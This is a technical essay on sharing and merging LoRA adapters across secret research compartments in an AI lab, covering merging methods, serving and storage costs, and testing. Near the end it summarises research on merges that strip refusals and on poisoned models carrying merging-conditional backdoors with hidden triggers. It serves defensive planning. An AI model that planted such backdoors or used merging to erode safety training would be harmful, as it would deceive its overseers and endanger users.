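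The two results are compatible. Biderman and colleagues saw the largest gap when they trained on a lot of text, which is also when Schulman and colleagues would expect an adapter to run out of capacity. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* still describes a frequent shortfall in 2026, so a lab shouldn't assume that a default adapter will be enough.

The most useful finding for research agents is Schulman and colleagues' result that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at rank 1. Their explanation is that the model learns only roughly one bit from each graded attempt, because the grade only indicates whether the attempt went well. A compartment that trains on 100,000 graded sessions would then have about 100,000 bits to absorb, while a rank-16 adapter for a single large matrix holds 262,000 numbers, and a model has hundreds of such matrices.

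An adapter is probably large enough for what SUMMIT's agents learn from graded experiments. It is more likely to be too small if the lab also wants it to learn years of SUMMIT's documents and code. In that case, the lab can raise the adapter's rank or move SUMMIT to its own model copy, but neither step gives SUMMIT any of ALPINE's experience. The permission tests by Jayaraman and colleagues show that this lack of sharing is a separate problem from adapter size. In those tests, one adapter trained on two domains served users better than two separately trained adapters combined.

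### What secrecy did to human inventors

A much larger natural experiment took place among human researchers during the Second World War, when the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, especially in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped the patent's examination and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders at once at the end of the war.

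*The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019) found that secrecy was associated with fewer follow-on inventions, which build on earlier ones, and probably held back commercial use as well. The policy also seems to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended. This is the best evidence that missed combinations are a real loss, since it covers thousands of inventions and years of later work. However, officials chose the inventions for their military importance rather than at random, and these may have differed from other inventions in how much later work they would have inspired without secrecy.

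The loss inside an AI lab could be smaller than the loss under wartime secrecy orders. An order hid an invention from almost everyone who might have improved it, while a compartment still lets its own staff and agents develop an idea. A lab can also send a sanitised summary to another team, which wartime inventors were not free to do. But most of the wartime orders ended within a few years, and the inventions then became available to everyone. A compartment has no fixed end date, so two ideas that would be useful together may stay uncombined for as long as the lab keeps them in separate compartments.

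## What can go wrong when separately trained adapters or copies are merged?

A lab that has trained a separate adapter for each compartment can merge the weights to try to combine what the adapters learned. Merging takes minutes and needs no training data, so ALPINE and SUMMIT can share an adapter or a model copy without sharing their session records. If it works, each compartment's agents regain some of the skill they lost through isolation.

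Merging could also help staff with more than one clearance. A researcher cleared for both ALPINE and SUMMIT wants one model that covers both subjects. Eight compartments allow 255 sets of clearances, and training a new adapter on pooled data for every set in use would be slow. With merging, the lab can build any combination from the eight adapters it already has.

### How merging works

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the base model and $\theta_i$ the weights after training in compartment $i$. Merging works with the difference between them,

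$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0,$$

which researchers call a task vector. For a LoRA adapter, $\tau_i$ is the product $\frac{\alpha}{r}B_iA_i$. The differences can be combined sensibly only if all the adapters or copies started from the same base model.

The simplest method is averaging. With $N$ compartments, the merged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \tau_i,$$

so merging eight adapters shrinks each one's changes to an eighth of their size. Task arithmetic replaces $1/N$ with a number $\lambda$ that engineers choose by testing, usually a larger one:

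$$\theta_{\text{TA}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_i \tau_i.$$

Both methods let opposite changes to the same weight cancel. TIES tries to prevent this in three steps:

1. It trims each task vector, keeping only the largest changes and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, it adds up the surviving changes and notes whether the total is positive or negative.
3. It averages only the changes with that sign and discards the others.

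Engineers apply DARE to task vectors before merging them with task arithmetic or TIES. It sets a random share $p$ of each vector's entries to zero and divides the rest by $1-p$, which leaves the expected total unchanged. If $p$ is 0.8, two compartments' changes overlap at only 4% of the weights, so they conflict less often.

Suppose ALPINE's training raised one weight by 2 and SUMMIT's training lowered the same weight by 1.

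| Method | Change to the merged weight | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | +0.5 | Half of +2 plus half of −1 |
| Task arithmetic with $\lambda = 1$ | +1 | +2 and −1 added together |
| TIES, if both changes survive trimming | +2 | The total is positive, so TIES discards the −1. |
| DARE with $p = 0.5$, then addition | +4, +2, 0 or −2, each equally likely | Each change has an even chance of surviving, and doubles if it does. |

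With averaging or task arithmetic, neither compartment gets the change that its training produced. TIES keeps ALPINE's whole change and drops SUMMIT's, which is the wrong choice if this weight matters more to SUMMIT's work. DARE's result for a single weight varies randomly, but its four results average +1, and the randomness largely evens out over billions of weights.

Adapters raise a further problem, because the average of two rank-16 updates can have rank 32 and so may not fit in a rank-16 adapter. Averaging the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately would keep the rank at 16, but gives the wrong product:

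$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2} = \frac{B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1}{4}.$$

The last two terms multiply one compartment's $B$ by another's $A$, which correspond to nothing either compartment learned. Merging by singular value decomposition (SVD) avoids these terms because engineers multiply out each compartment's $BA$ before averaging. SVD then splits the average into independent directions, ordered by size, and the engineers turn the 16 largest into a new $A$ and $B$. The average of eight rank-16 adapters can have up to 128 directions, so a rank-16 result may discard as many as 112 of them.

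### How much of each specialist survives

Merging can work well when the specialists answer self-contained questions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, used reinforcement learning to train five specialists from one base model, in mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and software tool use. They merged the specialists by task arithmetic with $\lambda = 0.6$ and compared the result with a single model trained on all five datasets. The table gives scores for their 4-billion-parameter model.

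| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | Instruction following (IFBench) | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.1 | 30.3 | 57.0 |
| The specialist for each benchmark | 58.4 | 49.0 | 63.9 |
| All five merged | 61.6 | 41.0 | 63.7 |
| One model trained on pooled data | 59.0 | 39.8 | 62.3 |

The merged model nearly equalled the specialists on average and beat the mathematics specialist at mathematics, but it kept only 57% of the gain in instruction following. Mathematics, science and coding supported one another, while instruction following had little in common with them. If a lab's compartments follow the same pattern, ALPINE and SUMMIT might merge well because both train language models, and a compartment whose work is unlike the others' would lose the most.

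Plain averaging did much worse in a similar experiment. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports a mean score of 53.7 across nine benchmarks when five specialists' weights were averaged, compared with 60.2 for task arithmetic and 61.0 for TIES. Averaging had reduced each specialist's changes to a fifth of their original size.

Agents that take many steps are harder to merge, since one wrong action changes everything the agent sees afterwards. *BACAM* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) merged four agents that specialised in web shopping, calling software tools, answering questions by search, and household tasks in a text simulation. The ordinary merging methods damaged tool use so badly that the merged agents did worse than the base model.

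| Model | Web shopping (%) | Tool use (%) | Search (%) | Household tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0 | 7.0 | 12.5 | 20.7 |
| The specialist for each task | 78.0 | 30.0 | 24.3 | 98.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 32.0 | 2.0 | 20.8 | 66.4 |
| TIES | 38.4 | 0.0 | 15.2 | 53.6 |
| BACAM | 77.2 | 38.0 | 23.8 | 88.6 |

With a different base model, Llama-3.1-8B, task arithmetic averaged 6.9%, about half the 12.4% that the base model scored without specialist training.

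BACAM, Li and colleagues' own method, adds the agents one at a time. It gives every weight a gate between 0 and 1, where 0 keeps the current merged model's value and 1 takes the new agent's value. The gates all start at 0. The gated model then attempts both new and old tasks, and training adjusts the gates so that it acts like the new agent on the new task and like the previous merged model on the old ones. BACAM also slows changes in parts of the network where learning the new task would disturb an old one.

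The order of merging affected the result. Final averages ranged from 56.0% to 62.8% over four orders, while the best rival method scored 41.1%. In the order that began with tool use, success on web shopping fell from 67.8% when its agent was merged to 56.8% after two more agents were added. When Li and colleagues added a fifth agent in a smaller version of the experiment, success on household tasks fell from 86.4% to 79.3%. A lab that merged in a new adapter every month would have to check for such losses each time.

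BACAM needs practice problems and a working environment for every task merged so far, but it doesn't need the correct answers. When each round used one practice episode per task instead of 20, the average fell to 44.0%. In a lab with compartments, anyone merging ALPINE's agents into a model that already contains SUMMIT's would need SUMMIT's research problems and somewhere to run them. The method that best preserves agents' skills therefore requires a limited form of the pooling that merging was supposed to avoid. Most of the rival methods used no task data, so part of BACAM's lead may come from using it.

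### Can a lab predict which adapters will interfere?

One plausible way to predict whether two adapters will interfere with each other when merged is to check the angle between their updates, usually measured by cosine similarity. This is 1 when the updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If interference came mainly from overlap between updates, adapters whose updates are at right angles should merge safely.

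*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in a system where users may activate only the adapters for their permitted domains. The adapters used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that stores the direction of an update separately from its size. The researchers merged two or three adapters by averaging and SVD, and then by a method that averages the directions on a sphere and handles the sizes separately. The spherical method should have done better if geometry governed interference.

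The two methods gave nearly the same results. With two domains, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.0053 out of 1 on short factual questions under both methods, and the results for three domains and for Mistral-7B were just as close. Angles between the adapters helped predict when the two methods would give the same result, but not how well the merged adapter would work. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that interference arises mostly inside the network, where separately trained updates act on the same internal features.

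That may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. A score of 0.0053 means about one correct answer in 190, which is too low for either method to show an advantage. It is also no better than the 0.0066 that their security audit reports for a model with no domain adapter, which suggests that merging destroyed nearly everything the adapters had learned. The size of the loss is unclear because the paper reports the average gain from a single adapter as 0.011 in one table and 0.118 in another. The paper attributes the tie to the updates being nearly parallel, but their average cosine similarity was about 0.15, which means they were close to perpendicular. And in a test with only 40 examples, *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that removing a direction of conflict before merging sometimes helped.

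In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that angles are a poor guide. They fine-tuned one copy of a small model to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale, and another to refuse harmful requests written to get past a model's safeguards. The two updates were almost exactly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. Merged models still refused 81% to 85% of the disguised requests, compared with 88% for the copy trained to refuse them. But they graded harm correctly at most 12.9% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the copy trained to grade it and about 25% for guessing.

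The refusal update was four to five times larger in every layer, so it dominated the merged model. TIES kept the refusal update's sign in 73.5% of sign conflicts, and grading accuracy fell to 0.6%. The refusal copy had trained on about 29 times as much data. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained it on an equal amount, grading still failed under averaging and TIES, so the amount of data wasn't the whole cause. Rescaling the updates to the same size before merging might help, but they left that test for later work.

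Update size is a concern for a lab because its compartments will have unequal amounts of experience. If SUMMIT's agents have run ten times as many sessions as a new compartment's agents, SUMMIT's update will probably be larger, and merging could erase the new compartment's lessons. The previous section's estimates suggested that small compartments have the most to gain from sharing, but merging may be a poor way to share with them.

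### Merging compared with training on pooled data

The main alternative is to train one model or adapter on every compartment's records. In the experiments on separate subjects, this had at most a small advantage over merging. Wu and colleagues found that pooled training scored 1.4 points lower than merging when the base model had 4 billion parameters and 0.9 points higher when it had 8 billion. In *To Mix or To Merge*, pooled training averaged about 61.2 and merging with TIES 61.0, although the separate specialists used considerably more total computing time. With roughly equal computing time, pooled training led by 4.15 points. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents on easier and harder tasks from the same benchmark, and merging them did as well as joint training.

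These benchmarks mostly test one skill at a time, and pooled training has a much clearer advantage when a task needs knowledge from several compartments. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) studied adapters that let a model answer questions about another model's internal activity. Two adapters had each trained on one such task, and a third had trained on both. None of the adapters had practised the test task, which was to find a secret word that another model had learned to hide. The jointly trained adapter succeeded 23.7% of the time. Neither single-task adapter exceeded 9.5%, and every way of merging them scored between 6.2% and 12.6%.

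Zhou and Rodolà then looked for the weighted sum of the two separate updates that came closest to the joint one, by choosing $a$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert \tau_{\text{joint}} - a\,\tau_1 - b\,\tau_2 \rVert^2.$$

The best weighted sum of the two updates captured 37% of the joint update's squared size on one base model and 30% on another. No weighting of the two updates can produce the rest. Gradually adding the missing part back raised success steadily to the full 23.7%.

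This is relevant to the earlier example, in which one of ALPINE's learning-rate schedules would make 40% synthetic code safe. A model trained on both compartments' records might learn that connection directly, but a merged model combines weights from two training runs that each lacked it. An agent using the merged model might still make the connection by reasoning during a session, if enough of each lesson survived the merge. Zhou and Rodolà's test doesn't cover that case.

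But pooled training requires the sharing of raw records that compartments exist to prevent. Merging exposes only the weights, which is a smaller risk.

### Combining outputs instead of weights

A lab can also run each adapter separately and combine the answers as the model writes them. In *SecureLLM*, Alabdulakreem, Arnold and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this for users with access to several "silos" (separately guarded bodies of data). They trained one LoRA adapter for each of three databases. The model had to turn English questions into database queries, and some questions needed information from two or three databases.

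The method runs every permitted adapter on the text so far. Each adapter scores every possible next token, and the system chooses the next token using the highest score each one received from any adapter. This suits database queries because usually only one database is relevant at a given point, and its adapter tends to give the highest score.

The error measure was edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct a query divided by the size of the correct query, so lower is better.

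| Method | Average edit distance |
|---|---|
| Adding the adapters' $A$ and $B$ matrices separately | 1.88 |
| Adding the adapters' effects inside each layer | 0.78 |
| Training one adapter on all three databases | 0.35 |
| Combining the outputs of three adapters | 0.21 |
| Training on all three, plus questions that span them | 0.00 |

The unwanted cross-terms described above probably contributed to the poor result for adding matrices separately. Combining outputs even did better than pooled training when the pooled data contained no questions that spanned databases. When ChatGPT rephrased the questions, the two scored about the same, at 0.30 and 0.28.

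An edit distance of 0.21 is still far from a working query, since a single mistake usually gives the wrong result. Alabdulakreem and colleagues don't report how often the combined outputs were exactly right. The pooled adapter correctly answered at most 1.7% of questions that spanned databases. The experiments used Llama-2-7B, a weak model by current standards, and a stronger one might do much better. The method may also suit research ideas less well than database queries, because an explanation of how a training schedule interacts with a data mix can't always take each word from one compartment's expert.

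Combining the adapters' outputs is clearly better for secrecy than merging their weights. The adapters remain separate files, so if the researcher loses her SUMMIT clearance, the system stops running SUMMIT's adapter at her next session. There are also no merged weights to steal or forget to delete. But the text she produced with both adapters still carries both labels.

### Who may use a merged model, and how to undo it

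Under the labelling rule, a merged model has the restrictions of every source. An adapter merged from ALPINE and SUMMIT is available only to people cleared for both, and a merge of all eight compartments is as restricted as a model trained on all their records. Once the lab lets people without all eight clearances query that model, the compartments are no longer separated for those people.

An adapter that answers SUMMIT's questions badly after merging may still contain details that an attacker could extract, so poor performance isn't a reason to remove its label. In PermDoRA, the merged adapters still showed a modest statistical trace of their training domains, with an AUC of about 0.61.

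The merged weights need more protection than access to the merged model's answers. After task arithmetic with a known $\lambda$, anyone who holds the merged weights, the base model and ALPINE's adapter can calculate

$$\tau_{\text{SUMMIT}} = \frac{\theta_{\text{merged}} - \theta_0}{\lambda} - \tau_{\text{ALPINE}},$$

which is SUMMIT's adapter, apart from rounding. ALPINE's staff should therefore not receive the merged file, even if the lab lets them use the model through a monitored service.

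Engineers can undo a merge with the same arithmetic. If SUMMIT's adapter turns out to contain something it shouldn't, they can subtract $\lambda\tau_{\text{SUMMIT}}$, provided they kept the exact adapter and $\lambda$. In the example above, the merged change was +1, and subtracting SUMMIT's −1 gives +2, ALPINE's original change.

With TIES, subtraction gives the wrong answer. TIES had already discarded SUMMIT's −1, leaving a merged change of +2, so subtracting −1 produces +3 instead of +2. SVD discards small directions, and DARE's random choices are lost unless somebody saved them. BACAM doesn't retain earlier agents. If the merged model is trained further, what it learns may depend on both compartments, and removing one adapter leaves that learning in place.

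A lab that might need to undo a merge should therefore keep every source adapter unchanged in its own compartment, so it can rebuild the merged model without the adapter it wants to remove. This is reliable for all the merging methods, and adapters take little storage. It works only if the lab treats the merged model as temporary and doesn't keep training it.

### Loss of safety training

Merging can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merged models from three base models, using either a mathematics adapter or a version of the base model that others had trained to stop refusing. They gave each merged model the same 400 harmful requests and counted how often it complied.

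On the two base models with stronger safety training, the mathematics skill did no visible harm. The version without refusals raised compliance from 20% to as much as 61% on one and from 17% to 54% on the other. On the third, which had weaker safety training and already complied 48% of the time, even the mathematics skill made things worse. Switching among four merging methods changed the results by at most 3.5 percentage points, so a lab can't expect to solve the problem by choosing a better method.

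Fixed requests were a poor test of safety. Two merged models that looked equally safe on them differed greatly when attackers could adjust their requests to the model. These adaptive attacks succeeded at most 12% of the time against mathematics merges on one base model, but 28% to 38% of the time on the other. Most of the weakness came from the second base model, which was even more vulnerable before merging. A lab should therefore test both the base model and the merged model against adaptive attacks before trusting either.

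Ma and colleagues outline a defence that needs no training data. It estimates which directions in the weights produce refusals and removes any part of a new update that lies along them. They report that this stops updates from stripping out refusals, without loss of capability. It doesn't repair a base model that was already fragile or prevent other kinds of erosion. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method, SafeMERGE, which merges only selected layers to preserve safety training.

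These experiments all concern refusals. A lab may care more about other habits in its research agents, such as reporting results honestly and staying within permissions, and the experiments didn't measure whether those habits survive merging.

### One bad adapter

With separate adapters, a fault in SUMMIT's training affects only SUMMIT's sessions. Merging can spread that fault to everyone who uses the merged version, whether it came from a carelessly designed reward or a deliberate act by an insider.

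Zhou and Rodolà measured how much of an accidental fault survives merging. They used adapters trained to give bad medical or financial advice, which had also become broadly misaligned and gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Merging the medical adapter with the financial one preserved 83% to 96% of the broad misbehaviour at every mixing ratio they tried. Almost none of it remained when they mixed the medical adapter equally with a harmless one.

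Mixing in the harmless adapter reduced the bad medical advice less than the broader misbehaviour. When the harmless adapter made up 40% of the mix, one model kept 10% of its broad misbehaviour and 37% of its bad medical advice. A lab that checked the merged model only with general questions could find little wrong while the original fault remained. In a separate test, even a 10% share of an adapter with strong safety behaviour removed both faults, so the choice of adapter matters a good deal.

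A fault that all eight adapters share may be more worrying for a lab. If every compartment trains its agents with the same flawed grader, each adapter could learn the same bad habit, and averaging would preserve that habit while diluting what the adapters learned from only one compartment. The experiment with two misaligned adapters suggests this outcome, though it used models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and a much cruder fault.

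Deliberate poisoning is harder to dilute. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows across nine models and four merging methods that an attacker can prepare models that behave safely on their own but become unsafe when merged. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), one poisoned model was enough to compromise merges of two to five models. Harmful requests succeeded more than 95% of the time with a hidden trigger and never without it, so tests without the trigger would have missed the attack.

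Testing each adapter before merging is therefore not enough. The survey describes earlier work in which averaging a poisoned model with clean ones removed the hidden behaviour, but it also describes attacks designed to survive merging. A lab can't rely on averaging to remove hidden behaviour if the attacker expects it. Records of who trained each adapter, and on what data, would at least help investigators find the poisoned one, and unchanged copies of the others would let engineers rebuild the model without it.

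Merging many adapters may itself be a risk. In the same poisoning experiments, the merged model's ordinary safety training began to fail once the merge included more than five models, probably because the updates interfered with one another. Merging the adapters from all eight compartments would exceed that number, so a lab has reason to merge only the two or three that a given researcher needs.

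## What does separation cost in training, storage, serving and testing?

A lab that leaves most of its adapters unmerged has to store, run, update and test each one. The cost depends more on whether the sets of weights are allowed to share hardware than on how many there are.

### Storage and training

At rank 32, the adapter for an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix holds $32 \times (8{,}192 + 8{,}192) = 524{,}288$ numbers, 1/128 as many as the matrix. Suppose the base model has 70 billion weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each, and the same 1/128 ratio holds for all its adapters.

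| What the lab stores | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One base model | 70 billion × 2 bytes | 140 GB |
| Eight full copies | 8 × 140 GB | 1,120 GB |
| One base model with eight adapters | 140 GB + 8 × (140 GB ÷ 128) | About 149 GB |

A terabyte of disk space costs very little, but memory on a GPU, the chip that runs these models, is expensive. If each GPU has 80 GB, one copy of the model needs two GPUs and eight copies need sixteen.

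Training eight adapters takes about as much computing as training one on everything, because each compartment's records go through training once either way. Full copies need more memory to train than adapters, since the training software usually keeps several extra numbers for every weight it changes. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the requirement at about 100 GB for a model with 13 billion weights. In *EpiLoRA*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained an adapter for a model with 27 billion weights on a single 48 GB GPU, using an 8-bit version of the frozen base.

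### Many adapters on one server

To produce each new token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from its memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. It can use the same read for many sessions at once, which is called batching. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports that going from one session to 32 raised the time per step from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short texts, so the GPU produced about 27 times as many tokens per second. For longer texts the time doubled, from 17 to 34 milliseconds, which still gave 16 times the output.

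Batching ordinarily works only if every session uses the same model. Adapters get around this because the server can split the calculation in two:

$$W'x = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax).$$

The server does the largest computation, $Wx$, for ALPINE's and SUMMIT's sessions together, then adds each session's own small correction. Punica did this with a custom GPU program. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, built a similar system that keeps all the adapters in the server's main memory and copies only those in use to the GPU. On one GPU, they compared it with merging each adapter into its own full copy of a 7-billion-parameter model.

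| Adapters | Requests per second, shared base | Requests per second, separate copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | Not possible |

Throughput fell by only about 5% when the number of adapters rose from 5 to 2,000, so eight compartments are far below the limit. Newer systems are faster. With 32 adapters on an 8-billion-parameter model, Tran and Yu got 5,890 tokens per second from the widely used vLLM software on one H100 GPU and 6,220 from their own. *Scute* (2026) describes a server that fits 1,024 users' adapters on one workstation card, though these adapters are of even smaller types than LoRA.

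Adapters slow a session down by more than their size suggests, because the GPU has to calculate the correction in small steps, one after another. On one GPU, a single adapter added 16% to the response time of a 16-bit model and 43% to that of a 4-bit version, where the base runs faster but the adapter doesn't. Tran and Yu reduced the delay by calculating $Ax$ while the GPU is still reading the base weights. On an H100, this left a single session 9% to 14% slower than with no adapter.

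Adapters on the same server can also slow each other down. Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, found that in the slowest cases, users of a rank-8 adapter waited up to 84% longer for the first token when a rank-128 adapter ran beside it. They address this by putting adapters of similar rank on the same servers. A lab could simply give every compartment's adapter the same rank, which would also make it harder for someone in SUMMIT to guess from slow responses that ALPINE is busy, though heavy traffic could still reveal it.

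### Full copies lose the pooling

Sessions on different full model copies can't share a batch, so a copy that few people use leaves its GPUs mostly idle. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Aegaeon* that 94% of the 779 models on Alibaba's cloud service received only 1.35% of requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs.

Their solution swaps models in and out of a GPU between tokens, without waiting for a request to finish. In production this cut the GPUs needed for a group of models from 1,192 to 213. It would probably help a lab less. If requests for each of $M$ models arrive at random at rate $\lambda$ and take an average time $T$, the expected number of models in use at any moment is

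$$M(1 - e^{-\lambda T}).$$

At Alibaba, a typical request took about 17 seconds, and fewer than half the models were active at once. Research agents work for much longer. If each of eight compartments starts three one-hour sessions every hour, $\lambda T = 3$ and an average of 7.6 of the eight copies are in use. The system could still swap models while an agent waits for an experiment, but large models are slow to move. *ModelLess* (2026) points out that a model spread over several GPUs leaves no room for a second one on them, so the system has to hand over the whole group of GPUs to another model.

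### When compartments may not share hardware

A lab that applies RAND's rules on shared services (level 4) and separate facilities (level 5) to its model servers can't put ALPINE's and SUMMIT's sessions in one batch. Each compartment then needs its own copy of the base model in GPU memory, so eight adapters need about 1,129 GB instead of 149 GB, slightly more than eight full copies would.

Adapters therefore save almost nothing in serving under strict separation. The lab could merge each adapter into its own compartment's base model to remove the delay it adds, although with a 4-bit base, rounding may erase small updates. The lab could instead fine-tune full copies, which would cost more to train but no more to run.

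Small compartments waste more of their separate hardware than large ones. A compartment that always has 32 sessions running can fill its own batches and loses little. With a single agent, the GPU produces one token every 11 milliseconds, when it could produce 32 tokens in 13 milliseconds. A frontier lab with thousands of research agents can probably keep its big compartments' hardware busy, but a compartment with three researchers and a handful of agents will leave expensive machines idle.

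Each compartment also needs spare capacity for busy periods. Suppose the lab's work takes $D$ servers on average, with variance $V$, and splits evenly among $K$ compartments whose busy periods are independent. Each compartment's demand has variance $V/K$. If each keeps two standard deviations in reserve, the lab needs

$$D + K \cdot 2\sqrt{V/K} = D + 2\sqrt{KV}$$

servers. With assumed values of $D = 80$ and $V = 72$, one shared pool needs 97 servers and eight separate ones need 128, or 32% more. The gap shrinks if all the compartments are busy at the same time, for example just before a major training run, since pooling doesn't help when everyone wants the servers at once. It also shrinks if agents can queue overnight.

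### Can protected hardware restore the saving?

Confidential computing might let compartments share machines safely. The processor isolates a program and encrypts its memory, so even the machine's administrators can't read it. Before sending the program any secrets, an outsider can verify what software is running by checking a signed measurement of it, a process called remote attestation.

In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) built such a service for a private adapter on a public base model. The adapter's owner and the user check the attestation separately. The owner then sends the key that decrypts the adapter, the user sends a request, and all the computation happens inside the protected area. When the researchers altered the program but had it report its old name, the check failed before anyone sent a key or a request.

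The service took 0.94% longer than running the same model directly, and the outputs were identical in all 400 test dialogues. But both versions ran inside the protected area, so this figure includes the overhead of the service built around the model but excludes the overhead of the protection. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that protection reduced throughput by 4% to 8% on H100 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of about 1% to 3% on newer hardware with careful configuration, and 30% to 40% with standard settings. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, though the second figure is unfavorable to the technology.

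These overheads are small compared with the cost of idle GPUs. The harder problem is that the protection encloses a whole program. If each compartment gets its own protected area, each area again loads its own copy of the base model, so the lab saves on buildings and machines but not on memory or batching. If all eight adapters run in one protected area, they can share a batch, but only ordinary software keeps them apart. Li and colleagues tested one adapter on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, without a GPU, and left isolation between several adapters to future work. They also excluded side channels (leaks through timing, for example) and had to relax their own policy because the cloud provider's platform reported out-of-date security components.

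An earlier design, LoRATEE, comes closer to what a lab would want. It keeps the private adapters inside a protected processor and sends the base model's heavy arithmetic to an ordinary GPU, with the data disguised. Its developers simulated the processor's protection when they evaluated the design, so its real overhead remains uncertain.

### Combinations of clearances

In the earlier permission tests, the best answers for people with several clearances came from a new adapter trained on all the data they may see. Each of the eight compartments appears in $2^7 = 128$ of the 255 possible combinations, so training an adapter for every combination would take about 128 times as much computing as training one for each compartment. The 255 adapters would take up only 279 GB, about as much as two copies of the base model. But if ALPINE had to withdraw one document, the lab would have to retrain 128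 adapters.

No lab needs all of these combinations. There can't be more combinations in use than people with more than one clearance, and compartments exist to keep that number low. Colleagues on the same project also tend to hold the same clearances, so they need the same combination. The level 5 staff ban rules out every combination containing two of the most sensitive compartments. If the staff use six pairs, the lab needs 14 adapters and processes 20 compartments' worth of records instead of eight. If it covered all 28 pairs in case someone needed them, it would have 36 adapters and use each compartment's records eight times.

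Training may not be worthwhile for a combination of compartments that one person needs for a fortnight. Running the permitted adapters side by side and combining their outputs, as SecureLLM does, needs no new training, but a researcher with two clearances then takes up two places in every batch.

### Moving to a new base model

An adapter is a correction to one set of weights. Each time the lab trains a better base model, which can happen several times a year, it has to replace or at least recheck every adapter. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model on Apple's phones changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026, and that Apple's documentation ties each adapter to one version of the model.

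An old adapter sometimes won't load on a new base model. Between two generations of the open Qwen models, the number of layers fell, most of the attention layers changed to a different kind, and the vocabulary grew from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000. Reusing an adapter is risky even when the model's structure stays the same. In tests on tagging films as a particular user would, copying the adapters to an updated base model lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 23% of the answers that had been right.

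When the base model changes, the most reliable way to update a compartment's adapter is to retrain it on the compartment's records. Xu and colleagues give an example in which one adapter takes about four hours on an A100 GPU, so a company with 2,000 adapters would need 8,000 GPU-hours for each new base. Eight adapters would need 32 GPU-hours. A research compartment's adapter might need a thousand times as much training, which would bring the total for eight to 32,000 GPU-hours, but that is still small next to the millions that a frontier base model can take.

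There are also several ways to reuse some of the old learning:

- **Start from the old adapter.** ReLoRA combines the old adapter with the change in the base model, searches for the best weighting of the two, and then trains briefly. On one text-sorting task, adding both at full strength gave 35.6% accuracy, while the best weighting gave 77.2%. The full method restored adapters up to 8.9 times faster than its rivals. *GRAFT* (2026) also uses an old adapter as the starting point for training on a different base.
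- **Learn from the old model's answers.** Heirloom runs the old base with its adapter on stored inputs, records the answers, and trains a new adapter to give the same ones. On film tagging it came within 1.7 points of retraining from the users' original choices, although retraining kept its lead on writing headlines.
- **Convert the weights directly.** *Cross-LoRA* (2025) maps an adapter onto a different model by matching the main directions in the two models' weights, with no training or data.
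- **Prepare for the change.** *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) proposes training adapters from the start so that they keep working when the base changes.

Heirloom's approach could help with secrecy. If ALPINE deletes its old session records so that nobody can steal them, it can't retrain from them, but it can still train its new model on the old one's answers. The transfer has to happen inside ALPINE, because the recorded answers carry ALPINE's label. The film and headline tasks are much simpler than research, so a lab would be wise to keep the records until it has tested a transfer.

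A shared model also loses its accumulated learning when the lab replaces its base, so separation isn't the main cause of this cost. The lab then has to train again on all eight compartments' records, which gives a shared model's owners another reason to keep those records in one place. The lab can move notes to a new base without converting them, but advice written for an older model may not suit a stronger one.

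### Testing eight models, or one that keeps changing

The lab has to test each adapter as a separate model. To be 95% confident that a bad behaviour occurs in fewer than one session in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 test sessions without a single case, because $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. Eight adapters need about 24,000 sessions, and the lab has to repeat them after each update.

A shared model needs only 3,000 sessions per update for the same test, but it may change more often. Eight adapters updated weekly produce 416 new versions a year, while one model updated every five hours, as Cursor's was, produces 1,752.

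A shared model also needs leakage tests that isolation makes largely unnecessary. With eight compartments, there are 56 pairings of one compartment's secrets with another's staff. If the lab made 3,000 attempts to extract secrets for each pairing, each update would require 168,000 attempts, and passing would be weak evidence of safety against attacks that nobody tried. With separate adapters, the lab can instead test the access controls, which don't change when an adapter learns something.

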